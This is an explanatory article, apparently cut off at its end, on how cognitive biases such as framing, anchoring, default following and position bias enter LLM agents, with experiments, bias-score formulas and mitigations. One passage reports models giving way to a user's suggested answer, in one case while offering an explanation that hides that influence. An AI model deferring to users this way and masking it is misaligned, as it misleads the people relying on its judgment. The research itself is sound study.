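# How cognitive biases enter LLM agents through prompts, training data, reasoning and tool use

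## How an LLM agent works and what counts as a bias

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces more text. An LLM agent is an LLM that a surrounding program runs in a loop. The program gives the model a request, runs any tool the model calls, adds the result to the text and queries the model again. It repeats this until the model returns an answer instead of another tool call. The model's context is all the text it sees when it produces its next step.

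A cognitive bias is a systematic shift in judgment caused by something that should not affect the decision, such as the order of a list or the choice between two equivalent wordings. The term comes from the psychology of human judgment, but researchers now also use it to describe the behaviour of language models, without implying anything about inner experience. In an agent, a biased judgment can affect later steps because it determines what evidence the agent finds next.

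### One task, step by step

Suppose customers of an online shop can no longer pay, and an engineer asks an agent to find out why. Engineers call this root cause analysis. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) built simple agents for this task and tested them on recorded faults from two systems, one of them a demonstration shop. An agent like theirs would work roughly as follows.

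The context already contains a lot of text before the engineer types anything. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what comes before the user's message in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent: a system message, definitions of the available tools, standing instructions, rules about permissions, and a note on the environment, such as the folder in which the agent is working. Each message also has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest to lowest priority) that indicates how much weight its content should have. For the outage agent, the opening text sets the goal of producing a ranked list of possible causes, describes the kinds of component in the system and how they connect, and includes the alerts that the monitoring software raised. Suppose there are three alerts: slow replies from the checkout service, errors in the payment log, and high memory use on one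 machine.

In its first step, the model writes that the payment service looks like the source of the trouble, then writes a tool call to inspect it. Riddell and colleagues required a written justification with every call. The program runs the tool and appends the reasoning, the call and the result to the context. Here, the result shows that the payment service keeps timing out while it waits for a database.

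At the second step, the model's input contains everything from the first step plus those three additions. The model calls a tool that lists the database's neighbours in the system. The result shows that the database runs on the machine with the memory alert. A third call shows that the machine ran out of memory before the first payment error. The model then stops calling tools and writes its diagnosis: the machine ran out of memory, the database stalled, and payments failed.

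One detail of this process that matters for bias is that the old context stays in place. In Codex, as Bolin explains, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the last one, so the early guess about the payment service is still there at step three, next to the evidence against it. Codex replaces the history with a shorter list of items only when the text grows too long, and the model then works from that list.

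The other is that the agent's own actions produce part of the evidence. In *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), a set of test outages for such agents, an agent that tests a connection on the wrong port gets a real connection failure, which it may then mistake for a symptom of the outage. Agents also don't always use the evidence in their context. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) studied 5,000 recorded investigations and found that agents more often left decisive evidence unused in the failed ones.

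None of these steps changes the model itself, which acquired its habits of response earlier, in training. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, it learned to predict text from a huge corpus, and so picked up associations about databases, timeouts and the faults that people write about most. Fine-tuning on a smaller set of examples or preferences then turned it into an assistant that follows instructions and calls tools. What the model learned in these stages shapes its diagnosis, although the engineer did not supply it and cannot see it in the context. The cloud-incident agent in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) draws its hypotheses from technical documents, from logs and metrics, and from "its knowledge", meaning what the model learned in training.

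*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) traces models' biases to how the models are built and trained. During pretraining, models pick up human errors of judgment from human text. The usual architecture lets each position in a text draw only on earlier positions, so order matters regardless of the training data. Training on human raters' preferences can then amplify biases that the raters share.

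### The biases by name

Tversky and Kahneman (1974) laid the foundation for the study of human bias in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, which described three heuristics, or mental shortcuts. People judge whether something belongs to a class by how closely it resembles the class, judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and estimate a number by adjusting from a starting value. These shortcuts take little effort and usually work well, but they also lead to systematic errors, so an experimenter can predict which way people will go wrong.

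Two of their experiments on starting values show the pattern. In one, people had a few seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from one to eight. The median estimate was 512 when the sequence began with the small numbers and 2,250 when it began with the large ones. The right answer is 40,320. In the other, participants watched a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who saw 10 guessed around 25%, lower than those who saw 65.

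The biases that researchers report in agents go by the following names. The examples carry on with the outage.

| Bias | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | A change of choice when the same facts come in different words | The agent raises the alarm at "one payment in ten fails" and lets "nine in ten succeed" pass |
| Anchoring | A pull of the answer towards a number or piece of evidence met first | The ticket number ends in 90, and the agent puts the chance of a disk fault closer to 90% |
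| Default effect | A tendency to keep an option because it is already selected | The repair form opens with "restart" ticked, and the agent leaves it ticked |
| Confirmation bias | Seeking or weighing evidence so as to support the hypothesis already held | Having blamed the payment service, the agent opens only the payment logs |
| Sunk-cost effect, or escalation of commitment | Persisting with a failing course because of what has already gone into it | Twelve queries about the database have led nowhere, and the agent runs a thirteenth on the strength of the first twelve |
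| Position bias | A preference for an item because of its place in a list or text | The agent blames whichever service comes first in an arbitrary list |
| Tool-selection bias | A systematic preference for one tool over equally capable ones, for reasons unrelated to its usefulness | Two tools search the same logs equally well, and the agent nearly always calls the one with the longer description |

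The literature uses these terms more loosely. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) examines status quo bias, a preference for the current state of affairs even when a change would be beneficial, which is closely related to the default effect. Riddell and colleagues use "anchoring bias" to mean settling on one hypothesis too early and neglecting the alternatives, which covers much of what others would call confirmation bias.

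They also detected it differently, by having a second model, GPT-5, read about 3,000 records of investigations and mark the reasoning failures in each. In the records it marked for anchoring, the share of correct diagnoses was at least 15 percentage points lower. This association doesn't show that anchoring caused the wrong diagnoses, because a confusing outage could produce both.

### Four places where a bias can enter

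In *A Tutorial on Cognitive Biases in Agentic AI-Driven 6G Autonomous Networks*, Chergui, Rezazadeh and colleagues (2025) group the ways biases enter an LLM agent by the part of the agent where they occur. The tutorial is about 6G, the coming generation of mobile networks, in which LLM agents would allocate radio and computing capacity.

Their first entry point is the prompt. An instruction to "maximize throughput at all costs" can lead a network agent to a solution that ignores delay and fairness. The second is training data. A model trained on data from a region with one kind of infrastructure may favour that older design when it runs a more advanced network elsewhere. The third is reasoning. An agent may give too much bandwidth to the slice of the network that has sent it the latest or most frequent requests, or a security agent may look only for the kind of attack it already expects.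 The last is tool use, which they define broadly to cover how an agent stores and retrieves memories and how it chooses data sources and APIs, the interfaces through which one program calls another. An agent may favour recent logs over the full record, or keep using a familiar API when better ones are available.

These network examples are illustrations, not measured results. Chergui and colleagues took their measurements in two other set-ups: a negotiation between agents and a shared memory.

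The first example is also a doubtful case of bias. A framing effect requires the same facts to be presented in different words, but "at all costs" and "keep throughput high" are different instructions. An agent that neglects delay after reading "at all costs" may be doing what it was told.

The scheme is still useful as a map of the loop. In the outage, the opening text and the engineer's request belong to the prompt, the associations about payment faults to the training data, the first guess to reasoning, and the decision about what to inspect to tool use. The categories overlap, however. Giving too much weight to recent events falls under reasoning when the agent allocates bandwidth and under tool use when it retrieves logs. Chergui and colleagues assign the framing effect to reasoning, the interpretation of prompts and memory. Training data differ somewhat from the other three categories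 because they affect the model before the task begins and help determine how strongly it will later react to a given wording, order or description.

### Measuring a shift

A single answer cannot reveal a bias. If an agent allots 60% of a budget to advertising, researchers cannot tell from that answer alone whether an irrelevant number in the prompt influenced it. They therefore write each task in two versions, a control prompt and a treatment prompt, which differ only in the feature suspected of causing the bias.

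*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) gives a clear example of a test for anchoring. The model plays a marketing manager who must choose how much of a budget to allocate to promoting a new service package, with eleven options from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The control prompt contains only the question of how much to allocate. The treatment prompt adds a question before it about whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. Everything else is identical, so a consistent difference between the answers must come from the 87% figure.

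Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, turns such a pair into a bias score:

s = k(mean treatment − mean control)/(n − 1)

Each mean is the average of the option numbers that the model chose. Kraishan put each prompt to each model ten times because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. The number of options is n, so the largest possible difference between the means is n − 1, and dividing by it keeps the score between −1 and +1. The term k is +1 if the bias would push people towards the higher-numbered options on that item and −1 if it would push them towards the lower-numbered ones.

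If the mean answer on the eleven-point scale is 5 in the control and 7 in the treatment, and k = +1, the score is (7 − 5)/10 = 0.2. On the marketing task, that would be a move from 40% of the budget to 60%, which is a fifth of the scale in the direction people tend to move. If people tended to move down on that item, k would be −1 and the same answers would score −0.2.

A negative score still indicates sensitivity to the feature, but in the opposite direction from humans. Kraishan therefore looks at the absolute value of the score as well as the signed score. Otherwise, +0.2 on one item and −0.2 on another would average to zero, even though the model's answers shifted on both. A zero on a single item shows only that the mean did not change. If every control answer is 6 and the treatment answers split evenly between 1 and 11, the score is zero even though the model's answers clearly changed.

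Bias scores from different studies are not always directly comparable. In the version of their score that they use most, Malberg and colleagues divide the difference between two answers by the larger answer. On a seven-point scale, a move from 1 to 3 then scores 0.67 and a move from 5 to 7 scores 0.29, while Kraishan's formula gives 0.33 for both.

Researchers using tools of this kind have found widespread shifts. Malberg and colleagues tested 20 models from 2024 for 30 biases, using 30,000 test cases in 200 management scenarios, and found each bias in at least some of the models. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, September 2025) covered eight biases in 45 models and reported that between 17.8% and 57.3% of 2.8 million responses fitted the bias in question. That range is harder to interpret than a bias score because it is the share of answers that look biased,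 and the models might have given some of those answers without being prompted toward them.

The direction of the shifts is less certain than their existence. Malberg and colleagues found that, on average, models shifted in the same direction as humans for most biases, including framing and anchoring. Kraishan tested seven mostly newer models on 30 items from the same benchmark and found that anchoring was still in the human direction, at +0.163 on average, but framing had reversed to −0.336. The two studies used different scoring methods, and Kraishan used only five items per bias, so the change of sign is more informative than the exact figures. None of the three studies covers the leading models of late 2026.

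### When a shift is an error

Kraishan notes that the score measures susceptibility to a manipulation, not the quality of either answer, so a shift in the answer doesn't by itself show that the agent made a mistake. Any shift at all is an error only if the feature that caused it carries no information relevant to the decision. If the feature does carry relevant information, some shift is correct, and a critic has to show that the agent shifted too much or too little.

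The wheel of fortune example clearly counts as bias, because where a wheel stops gives no information about African countries. Other standard examples are weaker. Knipper and colleagues describe an electrician and a therapist, one wearing overalls and boots and the other dress trousers and a shirt. They count it as bias to pick the smartly dressed person as the therapist, because they consider either person equally likely to be the therapist. But electricians wear overalls more often than therapists do, so the clothes are evidence of occupation, and it would be a mistake to ignore them unless the task says they were handed out at random.

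The 87% in the marketing task is an intermediate case. The program that built the tests inserted the number, so it means nothing in the experiment, but the model has no access to that fact. At work, someone who asks whether you plan to spend more than 87% probably has a reason for choosing that figure, and it would be sensible to move your estimate slightly towards it. The test for bias therefore has to depend on what the context gives a reader reason to believe. By that standard, part of a measured anchoring effect may be reasonable inference, though the score doesn't show how much.

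One way around the difficulty is to reserve the term "bias" for systematic, reproducible deviations from correct answers in tasks where the correct answer can be computed, as *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does. This stricter definition suits questions of probability or logic well, but it helps less with open judgments, which may have no correct answer to compute. For biases of judgment, such as anchoring and sunk cost, *CogBias* counts an answer as accurate if it matches the model's answer to the control prompt. This is effectively a paired comparison, because it uses one of the model's answers as the standard for another.

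Planting a fault provides a better test because the experimenter knows the true cause of the outage and can tell when the agent's diagnosis is wrong. The experimenter then varies one feature that has no bearing on the cause and compares the diagnoses. If they get worse, the change in that feature led the agent astray.

Philosophers have had this argument about people for longer. Writing for Vanderbilt University's Robert Penn Warren Center, David Thorstad describes optimists who hold that many alleged biases do not exist, are badly defined, or are desirable when properly understood. He also defends being willing to accept that some well-evidenced biases are real and harmful. Each attitude can be right about different cases, so the test for bias has to be applied case by case, and sometimes setting by setting.

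Whether an agent's habit counts as a bias can depend on how its input is arranged. Riddell and colleagues gave their agents the outage alerts in two arrangements, one in order of time and one grouped by component. Suppose an agent leans towards whichever alert comes first. In the list by time, this is a fair rule of thumb because causes come before their effects. In the grouped list, the same habit is position bias if the order of the components is arbitrary.

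## The wording of instructions

At each step, a language model uses all the text in its context to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the program picks a token using those probabilities. The calculation includes every word of the prompt, even words irrelevant to the decision. If an engineer types "customers are furious" above an outage report, the probability of each possible first diagnosis changes at least slightly, and the agent bases its first tool call on the diagnosis it generates.

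Most such changes are too small to matter. An experimenter who claims that a wording biases a decision has to show that it changes the answer more than a harmless rewording would, and that it gives the model no good reason for a different answer.

### The same facts in other words

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, produced a very large shift in LLMs' choices by describing the same vote in two short prompts. Everyone chooses A or B. People who choose A always survive, and people who choose B survive only if enough others choose B. The first prompt describes the outcomes for a single voter. It states "If you choose option A, you will survive", and that a B voter dies if fewer than half choose B. The second prompt describes the outcomes for the group. If more than half choose A, the B voters die, and if more than half choose B, everyone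 survives.

Wang and Zhang ran each prompt 20 times on each of 82 models from 11 families, telling the models to answer with only the letter. Option B received 4.3% of responses to the first prompt and 68.8% to the second. The Mistral models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, and the Llama models went from 0% to 85%. The DeepSeek models moved only from 25% to 35%. Excluding refusals and other non-answers raises the second overall figure to about 77% and barely changes the first.

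The two prompts describe the same outcome for every voter, except that the second doesn't specify what happens in an exact tie. But only the first states outright that A voters are always safe, and only the second states that a majority for B saves everyone. A model told to reply with one letter has little room to infer the missing fact. Some of the shift may therefore come from missed inferences, and some from a changed preference between outcomes the model had correctly identified. Wang and Zhang also suggest that isolation from other agents amplifies framing, but all their agents worked in isolation, so they had no connected agents to compare them with.

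A single pair of prompts can't show how common such reversals are. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, built a test from 24,070 scenarios in four domains: moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between a person's roles, such as parent and employee. Each scenario offers two options. A language model rewrote the scenarios in three ways, with instructions to keep the facts:

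- A value-laden retelling stresses one moral concern. A post with a harmful ideology becomes either "a post unsafe for people" or "a contested idea raising an open debate".
- A change of time horizon describes one option in terms of right now and the other in terms of the long run.
- A vivid version makes the consequences of one option more concrete.

The flip rate is the share of scenarios in which the model's choice changes after the rewrite. Hwang and colleagues also measured flips after paraphrases, which change the words but add no frame. The table gives the flip rate for each kind of rewrite as a percentage, with the paraphrase figure in brackets.

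| Rewrite | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-laden retelling | 39.9 (18.0) | 36.3 (21.4) | 47.2 (21.5) |
| Time horizon | 30.2 (23.3) | 23.0 (15.9) | 37.9 (19.8) |
| Vividness | 17.4 (18.5) | 8.6 (11.3) | 14.0 (14.0) |

These models switched their choice in 11% to 23% of cases when only the phrasing changed (the figures in brackets). The value-laden retelling added 15 to 26 percentage points to this background rate, the time horizon added 7 to 18, and vividness added nothing. Hwang and colleagues' headline figure, an average flip rate of 28.6%, includes the background. They also aimed the frames against each model's first choice, for instance by giving the short-term wording to the option it had rejected, so the flip rates should be higher than with frames picked at random.

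Another weakness of the time-horizon figures is that the rewrites may change the facts as well as the framing. The highest flip rate was in medical triage, where Llama's choices flipped 78.8% of the time, compared with 42.2% for paraphrases. Triage depends on urgency, so a doctor who reads "right now" beside one patient and "in the long run" beside another learns something about who can wait. In one of the published examples, a plan to fund a community's "immediate needs" becomes a plan to fund its "enduring needs", which is arguably a different plan. A model graded the rewrites highly for preserving the facts, but its grades agreed less with human raters' on that criterion than on any other. The value-laden retellings are better evidence of a framing effect, though they can also change what a reader would reasonably take to be the main issue.

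Hwang and colleagues then tried to reduce the flips. Instructing the models to judge objectively raised the overall flip rate from 28.6% to 50.7% in Llama, from 21.9% to 52.3% in Mistral and from 32.3% to 53.1% in Qwen. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the choice also raised it. But two answers chosen by coin toss would differ half the time, so flip rates near 50% on a two-option question suggest that the instruction made the answers less stable in general. Hwang and colleagues note that these prompts also changed the answers to the unframed scenarios. The result is a good reason not to rely on such an instruction, but it is weaker evidence that asking for objectivity strengthens the effect of the frames.

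Their own method, VALIGN, edits the model's internal state while it reads the prompt. At each layer of the network, a long list of numbers, h, represents the text so far. VALIGN first asks the model what values it bases its decisions on and extracts from its internal state a direction, w, that stands for those values. It then compares framed and unframed scenarios to find four directions, v₁ to v₄, along which changes of time horizon and vividness move h the most. When the model has a decision to make, VALIGN adds a system message telling it to "let your core values guide your judgment", moves h towards w, and removes whatever part of the result lies along the four directions:

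h′ = (h + αw) − Σᵢ [(h + αw) · vᵢ]vᵢ

Here α sets the strength of the push towards w. The flip rate fell to 13.2% in Llama, 18.2% in Mistral and 21.1% in Qwen. In the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, it fell from 86.1% to 38.2%. The high starting rate suggests that size alone gives no protection. The removal step was essential for some frames. Without it, Llama's flip rate under the time-horizon frame rose from 30.2% to 45.6%.

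Anyone who builds an agent can write a system message, whereas editing a model's internal state requires running the model on one's own machines. A system message about values alone brought the flip rates to 20.8%, 21.0% and 22.0%. It gave Qwen nearly all the benefit of the full method, Llama about half, and Mistral very little. The same kind of instruction in the user's message, before or after the scenario, helped only Qwen, and less than the system message did. All these figures measure how consistently a model chooses, so a model that consistently chose the wrong patient would also score well.

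### The user's own opinion

People who ask for a diagnosis often mention the one they already have in mind. In *Investigating the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Prompts*, Sun and Kok (2024) tested how such hints affect accuracy. They added slanted text to the end of questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. In some prompts, the user suggested an answer ("I think the answer is (B)") and asked what the model thought. In others, the user declared a statement true or false, or mentioned a recent news article that supported it. The crudest addition was the letter of an answer, repeated several times.

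The effect depended heavily on the model. On questions about whether a sentence about sport was plausible, GPT-4 scored 82% with neutral prompts and lost at most 4.3 percentage points with slanted ones. GPT-3.5 lost up to 17. Mistral 7B fell from 74.8% to 50.7%, about the same as guessing, when the user insisted that the statement was wrong. On questions about company accounts, suggesting answer B lowered its score by nearly 23 points. These models are long out of date, so the figures show that the problem existed but don't estimate its size in current agents.

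Such an influence can be hard to spot in a model's explanations. After the user suggested "implausible", GPT-4 called the sentence "Toni Kroos was caught offsides" implausible, saying that the correct football term is "offside". The explanation did not mention the user's suggestion, so a reader would see only a pedantic point about vocabulary.

Sun and Kok looked for the cause in the attention weights, the numbers that determine how much each earlier token contributes when the model processes the current one. They found more weight on the letter of the wrong answer when the prompt included the slanted sentence. But they added up the weight over every occurrence of the letter, and a sentence such as "I think the answer is (B)" adds another B, which would by itself increase the total somewhat. They also suggest that slanted sentences affect easier questions more, because accuracy fell most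 where the models had been most accurate at the start. On the hardest task, though, Mistral began at 54.7%, barely above guessing, so it had little accuracy to lose.

A user's opinion is also evidence. An engineer who suspects the payment service may know about last night's update, so an agent should not ignore the suspicion. Sun and Kok measured a failure to give the opinion the right weight, which was possible because the right answers were known. In a real outage, the opinion can do further damage because a hypothesis suggested at the start also influences what an agent looks for.

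### Distressing text

Some text in an agent's context takes no side on the question, as when a user describes a car accident and then asks for help with the weekly shopping. In *Inducing anxiety in large language models increases exploration and bias* (2023), prompts designed to induce anxiety made GPT-3.5 explore more in a decision task. On a test covering biases such as racism and ageism, they also led to more biased answers than prompts designed to induce happiness.

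Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues found in *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* that traumatic stories raised the anxiety GPT-4 reported. Adding mindfulness exercises to the prompt lowered it, but not to its original level. These self-reports don't establish that the model felt anything or that its decisions changed.

*Inducing State Anxiety in LLM Agents Reproduces Human-Like Biases in Consumer Decision-Making* extended the question to agents performing a task. Three models (ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) shopped for groceries on a limited budget. The paper reports that inducing anxiety reproduced human-like biases in their choices.

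Such a change may not always be an error. If the distressing story is the user's own, they may well want different food after a terrible day. The case for calling the change a bias is much stronger when the story is plainly someone else's, as when the agent has just summarised a news article for the user.

### Values filled in beforehand

Agents often encounter forms and settings with default values. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026) measured how strongly models favor such defaults. In each of two four-player games, the model made one decision without knowing what the others would do.

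In the extraction game, each of four players takes between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared resource. Each token is worth 2.3 − 0.025X points, where X is the total the group takes, so taking more lowers the value of everyone's tokens. The group earns the most if each player takes about 11.5. If each player instead maximizes their own points, they take about 18.4 each. This is the Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own choice. In the contribution game, each player starts with 50 units and gives between 0 and 30 to a common account. If the group gives at least 60 (a fair share of 15 each), the players keep what they have left. Otherwise they lose 90% of it.

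Montero-Porras and colleagues first recorded each model's choices without a pre-filled value. They then added a line such as "Your extraction this round: 26", followed by one of four sentences about the value. They tried six values in the extraction game and three in the contribution game. The seven models were GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and its mini and nano versions, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 9B. The experimenters needed access to the probabilities of answer tokens, which ruled out Claude and Gemini, so that they could read how likely each number was instead of asking hundreds of times.

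They call their main measure net pull:

net pull = P(value when pre-filled) − P(same value with nothing filled in)

Take a model that would choose 26 with a probability of 0.02 if left alone, and suppose that this rises to 0.62 when the form already contains 26. The net pull is 0.62 − 0.02 = 0.60. If the probability had fallen from 0.40 to 0.10, the net pull would be −0.30, and pre-filling the value would have driven the model away from it. (These numbers are made up for illustration.)

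The table shows the average net pull for each sentence, with 26 standing in for whichever value was pre-filled.

| Sentence after the pre-filled value | Extraction game | Contribution game |
|---|---|---|
| "This value is pre-selected for you; you can change it if you want." | 0.529 | 0.412 |
| "The value 26 has been pre-filled; you may keep it or choose another." | 0.703 | 0.433 |
| "A value of 26 is shown by default; select whatever number you prefer." | 0.415 | 0.149 |
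| "The system suggests 26; choose your preferred number." | 0.699 | 0.321 |

All the averages are positive, and the lowest in both games is for the third sentence, which is the most permissive. Individual models' results varied much more across the sentences than the averages did. When 26 was filled in, Qwen chose it with a probability of 0.27 after the first sentence, 0.90 after the second, 0.00 after the third and 0.90 after the fourth. GPT-5.1 hardly varied, choosing it with a probability of 0.92 or more after all four.

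The results of Montero-Porras and colleagues show that a test with one fixed sentence measures a combination of model and sentence, and that a small edit to the form may change its result. The results don't support their broader conclusion that the wording matters more than the choice of model. In the contribution game, Gemma's net pull was 0.00 with every sentence, while GPT-5.4 mini's stayed between 0.55 and 0.66, so no change of wording came close to closing the gap. In the extraction game, GPT-5.4 nano was an exception to the general trend, with a net pull of 0.43 under the first sentence and 0.74 under the permissive one.

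Two of their other findings arise partly because an option that already has a high probability has less room to gain. Net pull was higher when the pre-filled value differed from the model's own favourite (0.58 on average in the extraction game, with the first sentence) than when it matched (0.25). A model that already chooses its favourite with a probability of 0.70 can gain at most 0.30. Pull was also weaker when the models could choose only 0, 15 or 30, where each option usually starts with a larger share of the probability.

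People also respond to defaults in the same game. In an earlier experiment, human players who saw no default took 14.4 tokens on average in the first round. A default of 23 raised the average to 19.8, which is 63% of the way to the default, compared with 59% for the models. With a default of 11, people moved 44% of the way to it and the models went slightly past it. The effect on people faded over later rounds, but the models made only one decision, so it is unknown whether the effect on them would fade too.

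Montero-Porras and colleagues did not test why the permissive sentence weakened the pull, but comparing the sentences narrows the possibilities. Permission to choose freely can't account for the drop by itself. The fourth sentence ends with "choose your preferred number", which is nearly the same as "select whatever number you prefer", yet its pull was among the strongest in the extraction game. The sentences also differ in where the value seems to come from. "Shown by default" makes 26 sound like an accident of the form, while "the system suggests" presents it as advice. The pull may weaken only when the source seems unimportant and the model is also invited to choose freely. A cleaner experiment would combine each description of the source with each form of permission.

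A pre-filled default can be a recommendation, because whoever designed the form may have chosen a number that suits most people. Montero-Porras and colleagues list perceived recommendation among the reasons people keep defaults. An agent that kept a sensible default for that reason would be acting reasonably.

They included a default of 26 tokens to deal with this objection. It matches neither the group's best outcome nor the equilibrium, so they call it indefensible and argue that a model could choose it only by following the default. That claim is too strong, because 26 is close to a selfish player's best reply to ordinary people. If the other three players take Y tokens between them, a selfish player's payoff from taking x is x(2.3 − 0.025(x + Y)), which is highest at x = (92 − Y)/2. This is exactly 26 when Y is 40, and human players without a default took about 14 each, which would make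 Y about 43.

The comparison between sentences is stronger evidence. A model that took defaults as advice should follow "the system suggests 26" more often than "a value of 26 is shown by default", and this difference may be sensible. But the first two sentences in the table seem to recommend the value about equally, since both describe it as already filled in and let the model change it. The average pull in the extraction game still rose from 0.53 to 0.70 between them, and GPT-5.4's probability of choosing 26 rose from 0.27 to 0.88. It's hard to find a reason in the wording for such a large change. However, all the GPT models ran with their reasoning switched off, so the figures describe immediate answers.

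The easiest precaution for agent builders is to run important decisions both with the field empty and with it filled, since the wording next to a value affects how strongly that value influences the agent. In *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, Cherep (2026) also found that agents are sensitive to defaults, using a decision-making task adapted from one for people.

### Numbers that carry no information

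Unlike a pre-filled value, which somebody put forward as a possible answer, the number in an anchoring experiment may have nothing to do with the question. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) adapted Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment for six small, older models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B. In one prompt, a spinner stops at 10 or 65, and the model is asked whether the percentage of Asian countries in the United Nations is higher or lower than that number, then asked to guess the percentage. Valencia-Clavijo computed the probability of every answer from 0% to 100% and compared the probability-weighted average answers for the two spinner numbers.

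The higher number usually raised the average answer, so the anchor shifted the whole range of likely answers, not just an occasional reply. The typical rise was about 7 percentage points. The original human experiment found a gap of 20 points, but on a single question, so the comparison is loose. The number appears twice in these prompts, the second time as a benchmark in a question. A reader could take that as a hint, as with the 87% in the marketing task.

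To measure the anchor's contribution, Valencia-Clavijo divided each prompt into four parts and deleted them in every possible combination. The contribution is the average change in an answer's log-probability when the anchor is put back. In GPT-Neo, a small model from 2021, the higher anchor often raised the average answer even though the anchor's measured contribution fell. Valencia-Clavijo states that the method shows how the output depends on parts of the prompt but doesn't reveal the mechanism inside the network.

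In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) looked for the mechanism behind anchoring. They used 100 factual questions with nine numerical options each and began each prompt with a sentence about a slot machine that showed a low or a high number. In the control prompt, a string of Xs of the same length replaced the number. This design avoids the benchmark problem because the questions never mention the slot machine. They studied the pretrained and fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

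Their measure uses logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible tokens before it turns them into probabilities:

m = logit(correct answer) − logit(anchor's answer)

Suppose the correct option scores 6 and the option that matches the slot machine scores 3, so m is 3. If the slot-machine sentence changes those scores to 5.5 and 4, m falls to 1.5. The correct option still scores higher, but by half as much. On average, m fell in all four models for both low and high numbers, least in the pretrained Llama and most in the fine-tuned Qwen.

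To find which parts of the network carry that change, Owusu and colleagues ranked its components, and the pathways between them, by their estimated effect on m. The components are attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and blocks called MLPs, which process each position separately. To check a ranking, they ran the control prompt, kept the top-ranked parts as they were, and overwrote the rest with values from the anchored run. If m stays close to its control value, the parts they kept account for most of the anchor's effect.

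Pathways did much better than components on this check. On a scale where 1 means that even small selections recover the full difference, the best method for ranking pathways scored between 0.92 and 0.97, and the corresponding method for components scored between 0.60 and 0.71. Researchers have seen the same advantage on other tasks, because a pathway is a finer unit than a component. Still, the result suggests that finding and switching off one biased part won't eliminate anchoring.

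Low and high anchors acted through largely the same pathways. About two-thirds of the top 5% of pathways for one were also in the top 5% for the other, and pathways selected with low anchors worked almost as well for high ones. The important pathways changed more with fine-tuning. When Owusu and colleagues kept only the top 5% of pathways for low anchors in the pretrained Qwen, choosing them by that model's own ranking recovered 92% of the difference, but choosing them by the fine-tuned version's ranking recovered just 29%. A repair made before fine-tuning would therefore need to be tested again afterwards. The pathways were also concentrated earlier in Llama than in Qwen.

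These results hold for one kind of multiple-choice test. With two options, the fine-tuned Qwen's answers moved in the expected direction for both low and high numbers on 2% of the questions, compared with 66% with all nine options. Nobody has traced the same pathways in an agent that gives an open-ended estimate, and these results don't show whether longer reasoning weakens the anchor.

Builders can also deal with an anchor from outside the model, by changing the number itself. Chergui and colleagues did this for agents that negotiate over a mobile network's resources, each on behalf of a different slice. They replaced the fixed rule that had set the agents' opening positions with random draws from a truncated Weibull distribution, a lopsided bell curve cut off at the ends so that no opening falls outside the permitted range. The agents then used more of the slack in their service agreements,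 which roughly doubled the energy savings, to a peak of 25%, without breaking the limits on delay. The model had only a billion parameters and answered in under a second on a local graphics card.

That result is useful for network operators, but it doesn't clearly show that random openings cure anchoring. An agent can learn something about what the other side wants from its opening offer, so some pull towards that offer is reasonable. The energy savings could come from reduced anchoring, but random openings also lead the agents to try a wider range of deals, which could save energy even if neither agent had been anchored to begin with.

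## Training data, fine-tuning and architecture

In the contribution game, a pre-filled number strongly shifted GPT-5.4 mini's contributions toward that number but had no effect on Gemma's. The prompts were identical, so the difference came from the models.

Song and colleagues identify three sources of bias, and pretraining text, fine-tuning and the network's design can each produce the same behaviour. Suppose the outage agent tends to blame whichever service is listed first. It may have learned from its pretraining text that writers put important things first. The right answer may have come first too often in its fine-tuning examples. Or the network may give early text more influence regardless of content. *Maya a1* (2026) quotes a warning about the fine-tuning cause from the code of Laya, a model that scores lists of options. The training scripts keep the options in the question's order,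 "so the model can learn a position prior". Shuffling the options in the training examples would address that cause but would not change the network's design.

### What fine-tuning adds

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compares pretrained models with their fine-tuned versions on three biases. The bias score is the share of treatment answers that pick a target option minus the share of control answers that pick it.

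For the certainty effect, one control prompt offers a choice between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000. The treatment prompt multiplies both chances by four, which makes the $3,000 certain. In the standard theory of rational choice, this shouldn't change which option is better, but people often switch to the sure $3,000. For belief bias, the model judges whether a conclusion follows from two premises. The controls use made-up words and the treatments use real ones, so the two belief scores measure how much more often the model is right when plausibility and logic agree. The decoy test adds a third product that is clearly worse than one of the first two, and checks whether the model moves towards the better product of that pair.

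The table gives each score before and after fine-tuning. The GPT-3 column compares the original model with text-davinci-003, which had both instruction tuning and training on human feedback.

| Bias | GPT-3 | T5 11B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 → 0.67 | 0.09 → 0.17 | 0.03 → 0.29 |
| Belief, valid arguments | 0.00 → 0.21 | −0.03 → 0.50 | 0.01 → 0.26 |
| Belief, invalid arguments | 0.04 → 0.65 | 0.03 → 0.39 | 0.05 → 0.31 |
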